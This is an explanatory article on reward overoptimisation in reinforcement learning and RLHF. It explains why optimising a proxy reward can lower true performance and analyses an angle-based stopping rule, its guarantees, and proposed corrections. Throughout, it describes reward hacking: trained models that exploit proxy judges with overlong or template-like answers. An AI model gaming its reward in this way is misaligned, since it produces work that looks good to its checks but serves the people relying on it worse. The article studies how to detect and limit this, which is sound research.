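# When to stop optimising a proxy reward: stopping rules and their regret guarantees

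## Why can more optimisation of a proxy reward make results worse?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its actions and making high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the *reward*. The program's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, such as a robot's controller or a language model choosing the next word of an answer. A policy's *return* is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less.

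Designers can seldom write down the *true reward*, which expresses exactly what they want. Training instead uses a *proxy reward*, something measurable that tends to rise and fall with the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the relation with students and exams. Exam marks are the proxy reward, knowledge is the true reward, and a student's working habits are the policy. Students who know a subject tend to pass exams in it, so marks are a fair measure of knowledge. A little pressure to score well probably raises both, because students study more. Under enough pressure, some students will cheat, which raises their marks but not their knowledge. If cheating replaces study, they can end up knowing less than they would have under moderate pressure.

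This effect is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In training, the proxy and the true return often rise together at first. Then the true return flattens, peaks and falls while the proxy keeps climbing. The peak is the *turning point*, and training beyond it is *overoptimisation*. The proxy's curve may not show the turning point, so anyone training on a proxy needs a rule for when to stop.

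### The curve in language models

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of making language models more useful to people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) sets it out in three steps, for a model that summarises posts from the website Reddit:

1. Hired labellers look at pairs of summaries of the same post and choose the better one.
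2. The researchers fit a *reward model* to these choices. It gives each summary a single number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the odds that a labeller would prefer one summary to the other.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its summaries score highly with the reward model.

The reward model is needed because the last step produces far more text than people could rate as it is produced. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also makes this point. The method works up to a point. Labellers preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

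"Learning to summarize from human feedback" trained policies against an early version of its reward model, with optimisation ranging from light to very heavy, and had labellers judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The most heavily optimised policy wrote long, odd, low-quality summaries that still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

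Asking people at every point along such a curve is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a *gold reward model*, a large reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. They tested both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell, in a pattern regular enough for simple formulas to fit.

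The pattern persists in recent training methods. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to judge each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one, about twenty times as expensive, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the cheap judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, to 21.5 points below its peak by step 600. A constant bias in either judge can't explain why one score fell while the other rose, because it would shift that judge's whole curve up or down. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge whose errors change as the policy changes could produce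 this pattern, so they also checked which criteria the cheap judge wrongly marked as met. Those errors suggested that the answers relied on template-like shortcuts.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), counts automatic checks such as unit tests and mathematics checkers as imperfect proxies, like human and machine judges, because a check on the final answer gives the same credit to a sound derivation and a lucky guess.

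### Why the true return falls

An imprecise proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Each extra point of proxy brings, on average,

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

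points of true reward. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. The result disappoints anyone who took the proxy at face value, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Yet the fraction is always positive, so more optimisation still means more true reward.

The curve turns down only if the proxy's errors get worse in the places where optimisation leads. Gao and colleagues think this accounts for most of the decline they saw, and give answer length as an example. Suppose longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data. The model will then reward length everywhere, including in answers far longer than any it was trained on, where extra length no longer adds anything. Optimisation pushes the policy towards these very long answers because they score highly.

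Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an overoptimised model really has become better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy was the wrong target. Testing the proxy score on new questions therefore may not expose the problem.

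Not every imperfect proxy makes the true reward rise and then fall. A proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every output the wrong value but still ranks the outputs perfectly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, so optimising it does no harm. In the small simulated worlds of Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward fell in roughly a fifth of the runs. The true reward can also fall from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions was 0.500 at training step 15, 0.440 at step 30 and 0.333 at step 45, while the proxy rose. These figures would not show a brief improvement before step 15, but any useful stopping point had passed within the first tenth of the run.

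*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for best-of-n sampling and some related methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation grows stronger, under certain regularity conditions. The true reward can therefore rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall steadily. Where the theorem applies, a true reward that has risen and begun to fall will not rise again. But stopping at the first decline would be a mistake in the fall-then-rise case, which initially looks the same as a steady fall.

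### Measuring how much optimisation has happened

A stopping rule needs a scale on which to say "this far and no further". The number of training steps is a poor one, since a step may change the policy a lot or hardly at all. Most work on language models uses the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the trained policy π and the *reference policy* π₀, the known policy from which training started:

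KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over outputs y drawn from π.

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy is zero when the two are identical, and grows as the trained policy gives more probability to outputs that the reference policy would rarely produce. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* shows why KL divergence from the reference policy can measure the amount of optimisation. If we draw outputs from the reference policy until one falls in a chosen set, and keep that one, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. Accepting only outputs from the best thousandth therefore gives about 6.9 nats, and a stricter choice gives more. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.6 nats for the best of 4 and 3.2 for the best of 64. In OpenAI's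 early work on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need an n of around 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

A policy's KL divergence from the reference policy also limits how much it can gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In this model, a policy within K nats of the reference policy can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K). Two nats therefore allow a gain of at most 2σ, and doubling that limit takes eight nats. Researchers call such a cap on divergence a KL "budget". Many training set-ups also subtract a KL penalty from the reward, partly to keep outputs close to the kind the reward model was fitted on.

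KL divergence is one possible measure of how far a policy has been optimised, and not necessarily the right one. In the online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao gave two modest reasons for using it: earlier work had done so, and it puts a hard limit on how much a model's outputs can change. It is fairly consistent within one method. Gao and colleagues found that KL rose steadily during reinforcement learning, and that models of two different sizes peaked at almost the same value. But it is misleading for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning produces far more KL than best-of-n sampling does for a similar effect. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or the true reward, while a small, targeted change can transform behaviour and barely increase KL. A limit in nats that is safe for one training method therefore can't be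 assumed safe for another.

### Two promises that a stopping rule can make

The *regret* of a policy is the true return of the best possible policy minus the policy's own true return, so an optimal policy has zero regret.

A stopping rule may guarantee that the true return never falls before training stops. It may instead bound regret, which means guaranteeing that the final policy's true return is within some amount X of the best possible. Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose the best possible policy has a true return of 100 and training starts from a policy worth 20. If the return rises without falling and the rule stops training at 30, the first guarantee holds, but the regret is 70. Not training at all would also satisfy the first guarantee, with a regret of 80. If the return instead climbs to 90 and slips back to 85 before training stops, the first guarantee fails, but the regret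 is only 15.

Karwowski and colleagues prove both kinds of result. Their stopping rule ensures that the true return does not fall, assuming a limit on how far the proxy can be from the true reward, and a separate inequality limits the regret. The rule is deliberately pessimistic. It stops training as soon as going further would lower the return under even one reward function that the assumption allows, although the return would still rise under most of the others. If the true reward is one of those others, stopping gives up further improvement.

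Even stopping at exactly the turning point can leave some regret. The policy at that point is the best one on the path that a single training run took, and a better policy may exist off that path.

### Two kinds of stopping rule

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule assumes a bound on the distance between the proxy and the true reward, measured as an angle. It uses only this bound and the proxy to compute the point beyond which further optimisation could lower the true return, so the true return doesn't have to be measured during training.

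The other approach estimates the turning point from data. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2023) first looks for the proxy value at which an independent evaluation stops improving, then trains the model to reach that value without exceeding it. The method is designed for rewards with several components, each of which can stop being useful at a different value. It does not rely on an assumed distance between rewards, and it has no guarantee about the true return.

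Each approach depends on a quantity defined by the true reward, which designers cannot observe or can observe only at great expense. If they could easily measure the true return at every step, they would stop training when it began to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues describe having people rate fresh outputs throughout training, which they call simple but expensive. Their own method still needs some access to the true reward to locate the turning points. The angle bound needs no such access during training, but designers have to justify its value beforehand, and they cannot tell from the proxy alone how far it is from the true reward.

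Experiments use a stand-in for the true reward, such as a gold reward model or a stronger judge. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up does not cover any gap between their labels and what people intend. Wahi goes further and calls true reward an idealisation, so a study should state what its independent evaluation measures.

If the assumed angle is larger than the real one, training stops too early, but the true return still does not fall. If it is smaller, the guarantee no longer holds, and Karwowski and colleagues concede that in the worst case the outcome is as bad as if training had never stopped. An estimated turning point can be wrong in either direction, and when the evaluation standing in for the true reward is flawed, the rule will stop training where that evaluation peaks.

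## How does a bound on the distance between two rewards say when to stop?

Karwowski and colleagues treat a policy as a point in space, training as a path through that space, and a reward as a direction in it. If the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions, a step that gains enough proxy reward for its length must also increase the true return. Their stopping rule specifies how much proxy gain per unit of length is enough.

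In a small example, a program chooses once among three actions, A, B and C. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 2 and 1.5. The proxy correctly ranks A last but wrongly ranks C above B. Training starts from a policy that picks each action a third of the time.

### Policies as points

A policy's position is its *occupancy measure* η, a list with one entry for every pair of a state s (a situation the program can be in) and an action a:

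η(s, a) = the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × P(the program is in state s and takes action a at time t).

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, a policy that stays in one state and repeats one action forever has an entry of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for that state-action pair and zero for every other pair.

To get the policy's return J under a reward R, multiply each entry by the reward for that state and action, and add up the results:

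J(π) = η · R.

This makes return linear in η, so a policy whose occupancy measure is halfway between those of two other policies has a return halfway between theirs. Return is not generally linear in the action probabilities, because what a policy does early on affects which states it reaches later. The occupancy measure already includes those effects, so multiplying it by the reward gives the return.

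A list of numbers is the occupancy measure of a policy only if it meets two constraints. No entry can be negative, and the discounted time spent in each state, which is the sum of that state's entries, must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted chance of arriving from elsewhere or staying put. The lists that meet these constraints form a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces, such as a polygon or a cube. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. On a face, some entry is zero, so the policy never takes a certain action in a certain state. With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

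The example has one state and one step, so the occupancy measure is the three action probabilities. They sum to one, so the possible occupancy measures form a triangle with corners A, B and C. Training starts at its centre. The triangle's faces are its edges, and on the edge between B and C the policy never picks A.

### The angle between two rewards

A reward also has one number for each state and action, so it is an arrow in the same space. The distance between the tips of two rewards' arrows can be a very misleading measure of how differently they rank policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large constant moves it a long way without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are close together, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

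The angle between the arrows solves that problem because it ignores their length. But the angle also depends on parts of a reward that may not affect the ranking of policies, such as a constant added to every score. For example, adding 10 to every proxy score changes the angle between the proxy and the true reward from 26.6° to 33.1°.

Tasks with many steps allow a wider range of harmless changes. In *potential shaping*, we give each state s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the policy cannot influence. Multiplying the reward by a positive number is also harmless, and so is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping that action's expected reward the same. Skalse and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that two rewards rank all policies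 the same way if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

Karwowski and colleagues therefore remove the part of each arrow that has no influence. They project the arrow onto the directions in which a policy can move within the polytope. Call this projection M, the true reward R₀ and the proxy R₁. The *projected angle* is the angle between MR₀ and MR₁:

cos(projected angle) = (MR₀ · MR₁) / (‖MR₀‖ ‖MR₁‖),

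where ‖ ‖ is the length of an arrow. The projected angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 180° when one ranking is the reverse of the other. It depends on the rewards and the environment but not on the policy that training starts from, so states that this policy rarely visits still count.

For a single choice, projecting a reward just means subtracting its average:

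- The proxy (0, 1, 2) becomes (−1, 0, 1), with length 1.414.
- The true reward (0, 2, 1.5) becomes (−1.167, 0.833, 0.333), with length 1.472.

Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives 1.5. The cosine is 1.5 / (1.414 × 1.472) = 0.721, so the projected angle is 43.9°. The unprojected angle of 26.6° made the proxy look much closer to the true reward than it is.

### Why the path bends

*Steepest ascent* moves in the direction that increases the proxy return most per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow a roughly similar path. In the interior of the polytope, the steepest direction is MR₁. As long as the projected angle is below 90°, moving in this direction also raises the true return.

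In the example, the steepest direction is (−1, 0, 1), which moves probability from A to C and leaves B unchanged. When A has no probability left, the path meets the edge between B and C and has to turn. *An implementation of steepest-descent augmentation for linear programs* (2019) describes the general calculation, which projects the objective at a boundary onto the directions that stay inside the shape. Here the only direction that still raises the proxy reward is along the edge towards C, because the proxy scores C above B, so probability now moves from B to C.

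| Point on the path | Probabilities of A, B, C | Proxy return | True return | Proxy gained per unit of distance since the previous point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1.167 | – |
| Path meets the edge | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 1.667 | 1.667 | 1.414 |
| Proxy optimum | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.707 |

The true return rises until the path reaches the edge, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. The best possible true return is 2, from always choosing B, and this path never reaches that return. The regret is 0.333 at the edge and 0.5 at the proxy optimum.

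The true return falls because the path turns. Along the edge, the path runs at 60° to the proxy's direction. The true reward is 43.9° from the proxy on the other side, so the path and the true reward are 103.9° apart. Moving at more than 90° to a reward always lowers its return.

The same turn can also be harmless. Suppose the true rewards were 0.5, 0 and 2. Their projected angle to the proxy is also 43.9°, but they lie on the same side as the path along the edge. The true return would then rise throughout, from 0.833 to 1.333 to 2. Someone who knew only the proxy and the angle could not tell which case they were in.

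A bend can turn the path in a direction that lowers the true return only if the projected angle exceeds the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. The latter angle is 30° in the example. In larger problems, the path may meet many faces, and under steepest ascent its angle to the proxy's direction never shrinks from one stretch to the next. This is why Karwowski and colleagues expect the true return to become more likely to fall as training goes on.

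### Which steps are safe

Suppose training moves from an old policy to a new one, and we assume that the true reward is within a projected angle θ of the proxy. Could the true return have fallen? According to Karwowski and colleagues' Theorem 1, some reward within that angle has a lower return at the new policy if and only if

[J₁(new) − J₁(old)] / ‖η(new) − η(old)‖ < sin θ × ‖MR₁‖,

where J₁ is the proxy return. The left side is the proxy gained per unit of distance. On the right, ‖MR₁‖ is the most that any step could gain per unit of distance, and sin θ is the share of that maximum that a step needs in order to be safe.

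The proof uses only angles:

1. Let d be the arrow from the old occupancy measure to the new one. Return is linear, so the change in return under any reward R is R · d. Since d lies within the polytope's own directions, this equals MR · d.
2. Let α be the angle between d and MR₁. The proxy gained per unit of distance is then ‖MR₁‖ cos α, and the inequality reduces to cos α < sin θ. This is the same as α + θ > 90°.
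3. Suppose the return falls under some reward R₀ within θ of the proxy. Then the angle between MR₀ and d is more than 90°. That angle can't be larger than α + θ, since turning from d to the proxy and then from the proxy to R₀ can't be shorter than turning directly. So α + θ > 90°.
4. Now suppose that α + θ > 90°. Take the proxy's projected arrow and rotate it away from d by θ, in the plane that contains them both. (If it comes to point directly away from d before that, stop there.) The result is a reward within θ of the proxy and more than 90° from d, so its return falls.

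Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for any θ up to 180°, but it holds only up to 90°, because sin θ decreases beyond that. At 180° every reward is allowed, including the exact opposite of the proxy, so every step that raises the proxy is a risk. But under the formula, all such steps would count as safe. The restriction matters little in practice, because no step would be safe with a bound above 90°.

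Because the condition is "if and only if", any step that falls short of the threshold would harm some reward within the assumed angle. Lowering the threshold would therefore break the guarantee unless we assumed more about the true reward.

### The stopping rule

Corollary 1 turns the theorem into a stopping rule. Before each step, the optimiser computes how much proxy return the step would gain per unit of distance. If the result is below sin θ × ‖MR₁‖, it stops and keeps the current policy. Every earlier step met this threshold, so none lowered the return under any reward within θ of the proxy, including the true reward if it is within θ.

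In the example, ‖MR₁‖ is 1.414. The real angle is 43.9°, so an assumed bound of 45° is correct, and the threshold is sin 45° × 1.414 = 1. On the way to the edge, the path gains 1.414 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold. Along the edge it would gain only 0.707, so training stops where the path meets the edge. The true return there is 1.667, its highest value on this path.

Any assumed bound above 30° has the same result, because 0.707 is half of 1.414 and sin 30° is a half. A true reward of (0, 1, 1), which values B and C equally, is exactly 30° from the proxy, and every reward closer to the proxy puts C above B. Assuming a bound of 30° or less therefore rules out the mistake the proxy makes, which is to put B and C the wrong way round.

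With an assumed bound of 20°, the threshold drops to 0.484. The path along the edge exceeds this threshold, so training continues to C and the true return falls all the way from 1.667 to 1.5. Failing to project the rewards would have the same effect, because the unprojected angle of 26.6° is also below 30°.

Stopping at the edge can also forgo true return. If the proxy was right, the true return could have risen from 1 to 2, and stopping gives up a third of that gain. If the true rewards were 0.5, 0 and 2, stopping would give up more than half. The rewards within 45° of the proxy span 90°, and the rule stops training because those in the outermost 15° on one side, a sixth of the range, would lose from the move along the edge.

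### Does the rule pick the best worst case?

According to Corollary 1, the policy where the rule stops also has the highest worst-case true return of any policy the run produces. The worst case is the lowest return under any reward within θ of the proxy. These rewards are all scaled to the same projected length, because otherwise a reward could be made "worse" just by changing its units. Measuring each return from its value at the start also removes any added constant.

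The claim is true in the three-action example. If the bound is 45° and every reward is scaled to the proxy's projected length, the worst-case gain since the start is 0.471 at the edge and 0.299 at C.

The rule does not always stop where the worst-case gain is highest, and adding one more action is enough to produce a counterexample. Let the proxy scores be 0, 1, 2 and 3, start from equal probabilities, and assume a bound of 20°. Steepest ascent removes the actions one at a time, lowest score first. The three stretches of its path gain 100%, 63% and 32% of the maximum proxy per unit of distance. Since 32% is below sin 20°, which is 0.34, the rule stops before the last stretch, when the top two actions have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The worst-case gain is 0.96 at that point, compared with 0.99 at the end of the path.

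The two answers differ because the reward that loses most on the last stretch gained enough earlier that, even after the loss, another reward has gained less overall. So the rule finds the last policy before a step that could lower the true reward, but a different policy may have a better worst case.

Karwowski and colleagues also propose a method that searches all policies, whereas the stopping rule follows one path. The method maximises the proxy return minus a penalty for moving perpendicular to the proxy's direction, which grows with tan θ. In the three-action example with a 45° bound, both methods choose the same policy.

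### Corrections to the published rule

The paper's pseudocode for this rule has the inequality reversed. Its loop keeps training while the proxy reward gained per unit of distance is *at most* the threshold, but it should do so while the gain is *at least* the threshold. The error appears in both the preprint and the version Karwowski and colleagues published at ICLR 2024.

The pseudocode also computes the projected proxy but then uses the length of the unprojected one in the threshold. If we follow it literally, the three-action example comes out backwards, with training running to C under an assumed bound of 45° and never leaving the start under a bound of 20°. Reversing the inequality is not enough to fix the pseudocode. If we add 10 to every proxy score, the unprojected length rises to 19.1, and a 45° bound would then require a gain of 13.5 per unit of distance, when no step can gain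 more than 1.414.

With r for the projected proxy MR₁ and t for the steepest available direction, taken to have length 1, the correct loop is:

while some direction still raises the proxy, and r · t ≥ sin θ × ‖r‖, move along t to the next face.

Corollary 1 contains another error, also present in both versions. It defines the set of possible true rewards as those within θ of the proxy whose projected length is ‖MR₀‖ = θ, which equates a length with an angle. The explanation after it refers to a fixed magnitude m, so the condition should be ‖MR₀‖ = m. Any positive m works, because rescaling a reward does not change how it ranks policies. The proxy's own projected length, ‖MR₁‖, is a convenient choice, and Karwowski and colleagues use it for their other method. The error matters little unless θ is zero, when the set as printed would contain only rewards that give every policy the same value.

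### When gains do not diminish

Corollary 1 assumes that the training method is *concave*, meaning that the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases from one step to the next. Steepest ascent has this property because the polytope is convex. If one stretch of its path gained more per unit of distance than the stretch before it, a straight shortcut across both stretches would stay inside the polytope and collect the same total gain over no more distance. The shortcut would then be steeper than the earlier stretch, so steepest ascent would have taken it instead.

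Without concavity, the true return still does not fall, because the rule checks every step before training takes it. But the rule may stop too early, because a poor step can come before better ones.

Suppose a training method in the three-action example first moved all of B's probability to C, and then all of A's. The proxy return would rise by 0.707 per unit of distance in the first step and by 1.414 in the second. With a 45° bound, the rule would stop at the start, leaving the true return at 1.167. If training continued, the true return would fall to 1 and then rise to 1.5. The final policy is better than the starting one under every reward within 45° of the proxy, but the rule would stop too early because it tests each step separately.

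Very large steps cause the opposite problem. If training jumped from the start to C in a single step, it would gain 1 unit of proxy over a distance of 0.816, or 1.225 per unit of distance. This exceeds the threshold of 1, and the true return at C is higher than at the start, but the jump passes over the peak. The guarantee covers only the policies that the rule compares, so the comparisons have to be frequent enough to detect a bend.

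### Smoother paths

Training methods rarely move the policy straight to a face and then along it. The methods in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments keep the policy partly random and gradually reduce the randomness. For a single choice, they give each action a probability proportional to exp(proxy score / α), where α is now the amount of randomness. As α shrinks, the path in the example curves from the centre of the triangle to C without touching an edge on the way.

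On this path, the true return peaks at 1.535, when the probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.02, 0.13 and 0.85, and then falls to 1.5. Steepest ascent reached 1.667. The curved path does worse because it starts taking probability from B long before A's probability reaches zero. Even perfect stopping can therefore give a lower true return under one training method than under another, with the same proxy and the same true reward.

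The rule still works on the curved path if the comparisons are frequent enough. With a 45° bound, it stops just before the peak, at a true return that is also 1.535 to three decimal places. With a bound of 30° or less, it never stops, just as on the straight path.

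## What does stopping by the angle rule cost, and how tight is its guarantee?

Karwowski and colleagues tested their stopping rule in small simulated environments, where they could calculate the true return of any policy. The rule prevented every fall in true return, but it often gave up a large part of the true return that further training would have gained.

### How often the true return fell

Karwowski and colleagues used four families of environments:

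- *Gridworlds* are square grids, from 2×2 to 14×14. The program can move in four directions or wait, and a run ends at the top-left or bottom-right corner.
- *Cliff* environments are grids of up to 9×9 with a cliff along the bottom row. Any move next to the cliff carries a 50% chance of falling off.
- *Random* environments have 2 to 512 states and two to four actions, with random probabilities for where each action leads.
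- *Trees* branch in two at every step. Half of the final branches end the run, and the other half lead back to the root.

The rewards were random within set limits. States that end a run usually gave a reward between 0 and 1, other states gave a penalty of up to 1, and falling off the cliff gave a penalty of up to 5. Some gridworlds also had a path between the two corners where moves had no penalty.

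For each environment, Karwowski and colleagues drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The proxies ranged from close copies of the true reward to nearly unrelated ones. They trained on each proxy with two methods. *Maximal causal entropy* adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, while *Boltzmann rationality* gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its long-run value. They calculated the true return at 27 levels of randomness.

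This produced 30,400 training curves. The true return ended below its peak in 19.3% of them.

That figure depends on the mix of environments and proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often a real proxy will fail. It also counts every fall, however small, and small falls were much more common than large ones. In follow-up experiments on random environments, proxies further from the true reward had larger falls and earlier peaks, as the geometry predicts. But the angle accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the size of the fall. Two proxies at the same angle can behave very differently because the outcome also depends on which way the path bends.

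### How much true return the rule gave up

Karwowski and colleagues then applied the stopping rule to the same set-up, using the actual angle between each proxy and the true reward. The true reward did not fall in any completed run. Numerical instability prevented 320 runs, about 1% of the total, from producing a result.

The table shows, as a percentage, how much true return the rule lost compared with training to the end under maximal causal entropy. The average losses under Boltzmann rationality were within about two percentage points of these.

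| Environment | Average loss | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44.5 | 12.9 | 44.4 | 71.8 | 14.4 |
| Gridworld with a free path | 41.2 | 7.6 | 36.1 | 70.0 | 62.4 |
| Gridworld | 28.8 | 3.7 | 21.1 | 46.5 | 20.6 |
| Tree | 20.1 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 35.6 | 48.5 |
| Random | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 14.9 | 43.0 |

The average loss across all the environments and both methods was about 26%, but losses varied widely between runs. In random environments, half of the runs lost almost nothing, while a quarter lost 15% or more. In cliff environments, a quarter lost at least 72%. Every family of environments included runs that lost practically everything.

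Stopping early can beat training to the end only if the true return would otherwise have fallen, which happened in about one curve in five. In the rest, there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could at best match the true return from training to the end.

Even when the true return would have fallen, stopping often lost more return than it saved, because the rule stopped well before the peak. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to these cases. On this line, the average loss from stopping is about 39% when the fall is tiny, and it reaches zero only when the fall is about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies. The results were widely scattered around the line.

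These losses are also the smallest the rule could have had in these runs while keeping its guarantee. A designer who didn't know the exact angle would have to assume a larger one, which would make the rule stop at the same point or earlier. The true return doesn't fall before the rule stops, so stopping earlier can't give a higher true return.

The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the rule is most suitable where it is essential to avoid a fall in the true reward, even if that means lower performance.

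### A loose bound on regret

How far can the policy be from the best possible one? Karwowski and colleagues' Proposition 5 gives a limit. If we scale both projected rewards to length 1 and θ is the angle between them, then

regret ≤ diameter − distance × cos θ.

The *diameter* is the greatest distance between any two points in the polytope, and *distance* is how far the final policy's occupancy measure is from the starting policy's. The diameter limits how much true return training could gain, and the second term is meant to measure how much it has already gained.

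We can check this in the three-action example, where the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and the true rewards are 0, 2 and 1.5. The triangle's diameter, the distance between two of its corners, is 1.414.

| Point on the path | Gain credited by the bound | Actual gain | Bound on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path meets the edge, where the rule stops | 0.340 | 0.340 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| Proxy optimum | 0.588 | 0.226 | 0.83 | 0.34 |

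The bound of 1.07 is very weak. The best and worst policies differ by only 1.36 on this scale, and the untrained policy, which chooses at random, has a regret of 0.57.

One reason is that the diameter runs from corner to corner, while training starts at the centre. No policy is more than 0.82 from the centre, so the best policy can't be more than 0.82 better than the starting one. Replacing the diameter with this distance reduces the bound at the edge from 1.07 to 0.48. With the diameter, the bound at the end of training would be 0.60 even for a perfect proxy, when the real regret would be zero.

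In tasks with many steps, the diameter may be hard to calculate. Karwowski and colleagues suggest 2/(1 − γ) as a crude upper limit, where γ is the discount factor. That is 20 for γ = 0.9 and 200 for γ = 0.99.

A more serious problem, shown in the second row of the table, is that the bound falls from 1.07 to 0.83 between the edge and the proxy optimum while the regret rises from 0.23 to 0.34. The proof assumes that training gains true return at the rate cos θ over the whole distance. This is exact until the first bend, because the path runs in the proxy's direction until then. After the bend, the path points elsewhere and may be losing true return, but the formula still counts the extra distance as a gain.

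The bound holds in this example only because the diameter is so large. It fails when three actions have proxy rewards of 1, 0.9 and −1.9 and true rewards of −1, 2 and −1, which puts the two reward vectors 61.7° apart. Steepest ascent first takes probability away from the third action. It then moves all the remaining probability from the second action to the first, which has a slightly higher proxy reward, even though the second has by far the highest true reward. At the end of the path, the regret is 1.22 but the bound is 1.03, so Proposition 5 is false as stated for runs that continue past the first bend.

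We can repair it by bounding the gain on each stretch of the path separately. If a stretch makes an angle α with the proxy's direction, its true gain per unit of distance is at least cos(α + θ), as long as α + θ is at most 180°. On the first stretch α is zero, so this lower bound is cos θ, as before. On later stretches it shrinks and can become negative. If we also replace the diameter with the distance from the start to the furthest policy, the regret bound in the second example becomes 1.22, exactly equal to the regret.

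The stopping rule is unaffected because it doesn't use Proposition 5. With a correct angle, it would stop at the first bend in both examples.

### Searching all policies for the best worst case

Karwowski and colleagues' other method (Proposition 4) searches all policies, not just those on one training run's path, for the one with the highest worst-case return.

Suppose a policy's occupancy measure is some distance from the starting one. Split the arrow between them into a part of length p in the proxy's direction and a part of length q perpendicular to it. (If the policy has moved against the proxy, p is negative.) The worst reward for this policy is the proxy rotated by θ away from the arrow. If every reward has the same projected length as the proxy, the worst-case gain since the start is

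‖MR₁‖ × (p cos θ − q sin θ).

Moving in the proxy's direction helps under every allowed reward, but moving sideways does harm under at least one of them. The formula's penalty for sideways movement increases with θ. The worst-case value is a minimum of linear functions, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a local peak below the best value.

In the earlier example with four actions and a 20° bound, this method has a slightly higher worst-case gain than stopping early or training to the end. Its policy picks the top action about 90% of the time and the next one about 10%, which guarantees a gain of 0.993, compared with 0.991 at the end of training.

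Karwowski and colleagues report experiments only for the stopping rule. A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), takes a similar approach with a different measure of closeness. It assumes a given correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and trains a policy to do well under the worst reward function with that correlation. In five environments, its policies had better worst-case rewards than those of ORPO, a method from *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that penalises changes in the occupancy measure. The method was designed to improve the worst case, which does not guarantee a better result under the true reward.

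An experiment with a language model suggests that the difference can be large. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained a model with half a billion parameters on a proxy reward model and judged it with a separate, larger one. It allowed the proxy's scores to be wrong by a limited total amount for each prompt, instead of bounding an angle. The improvement in the separate model's score peaked at:

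- 1.20 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method
- 0.79 when training maximised the worst-case return
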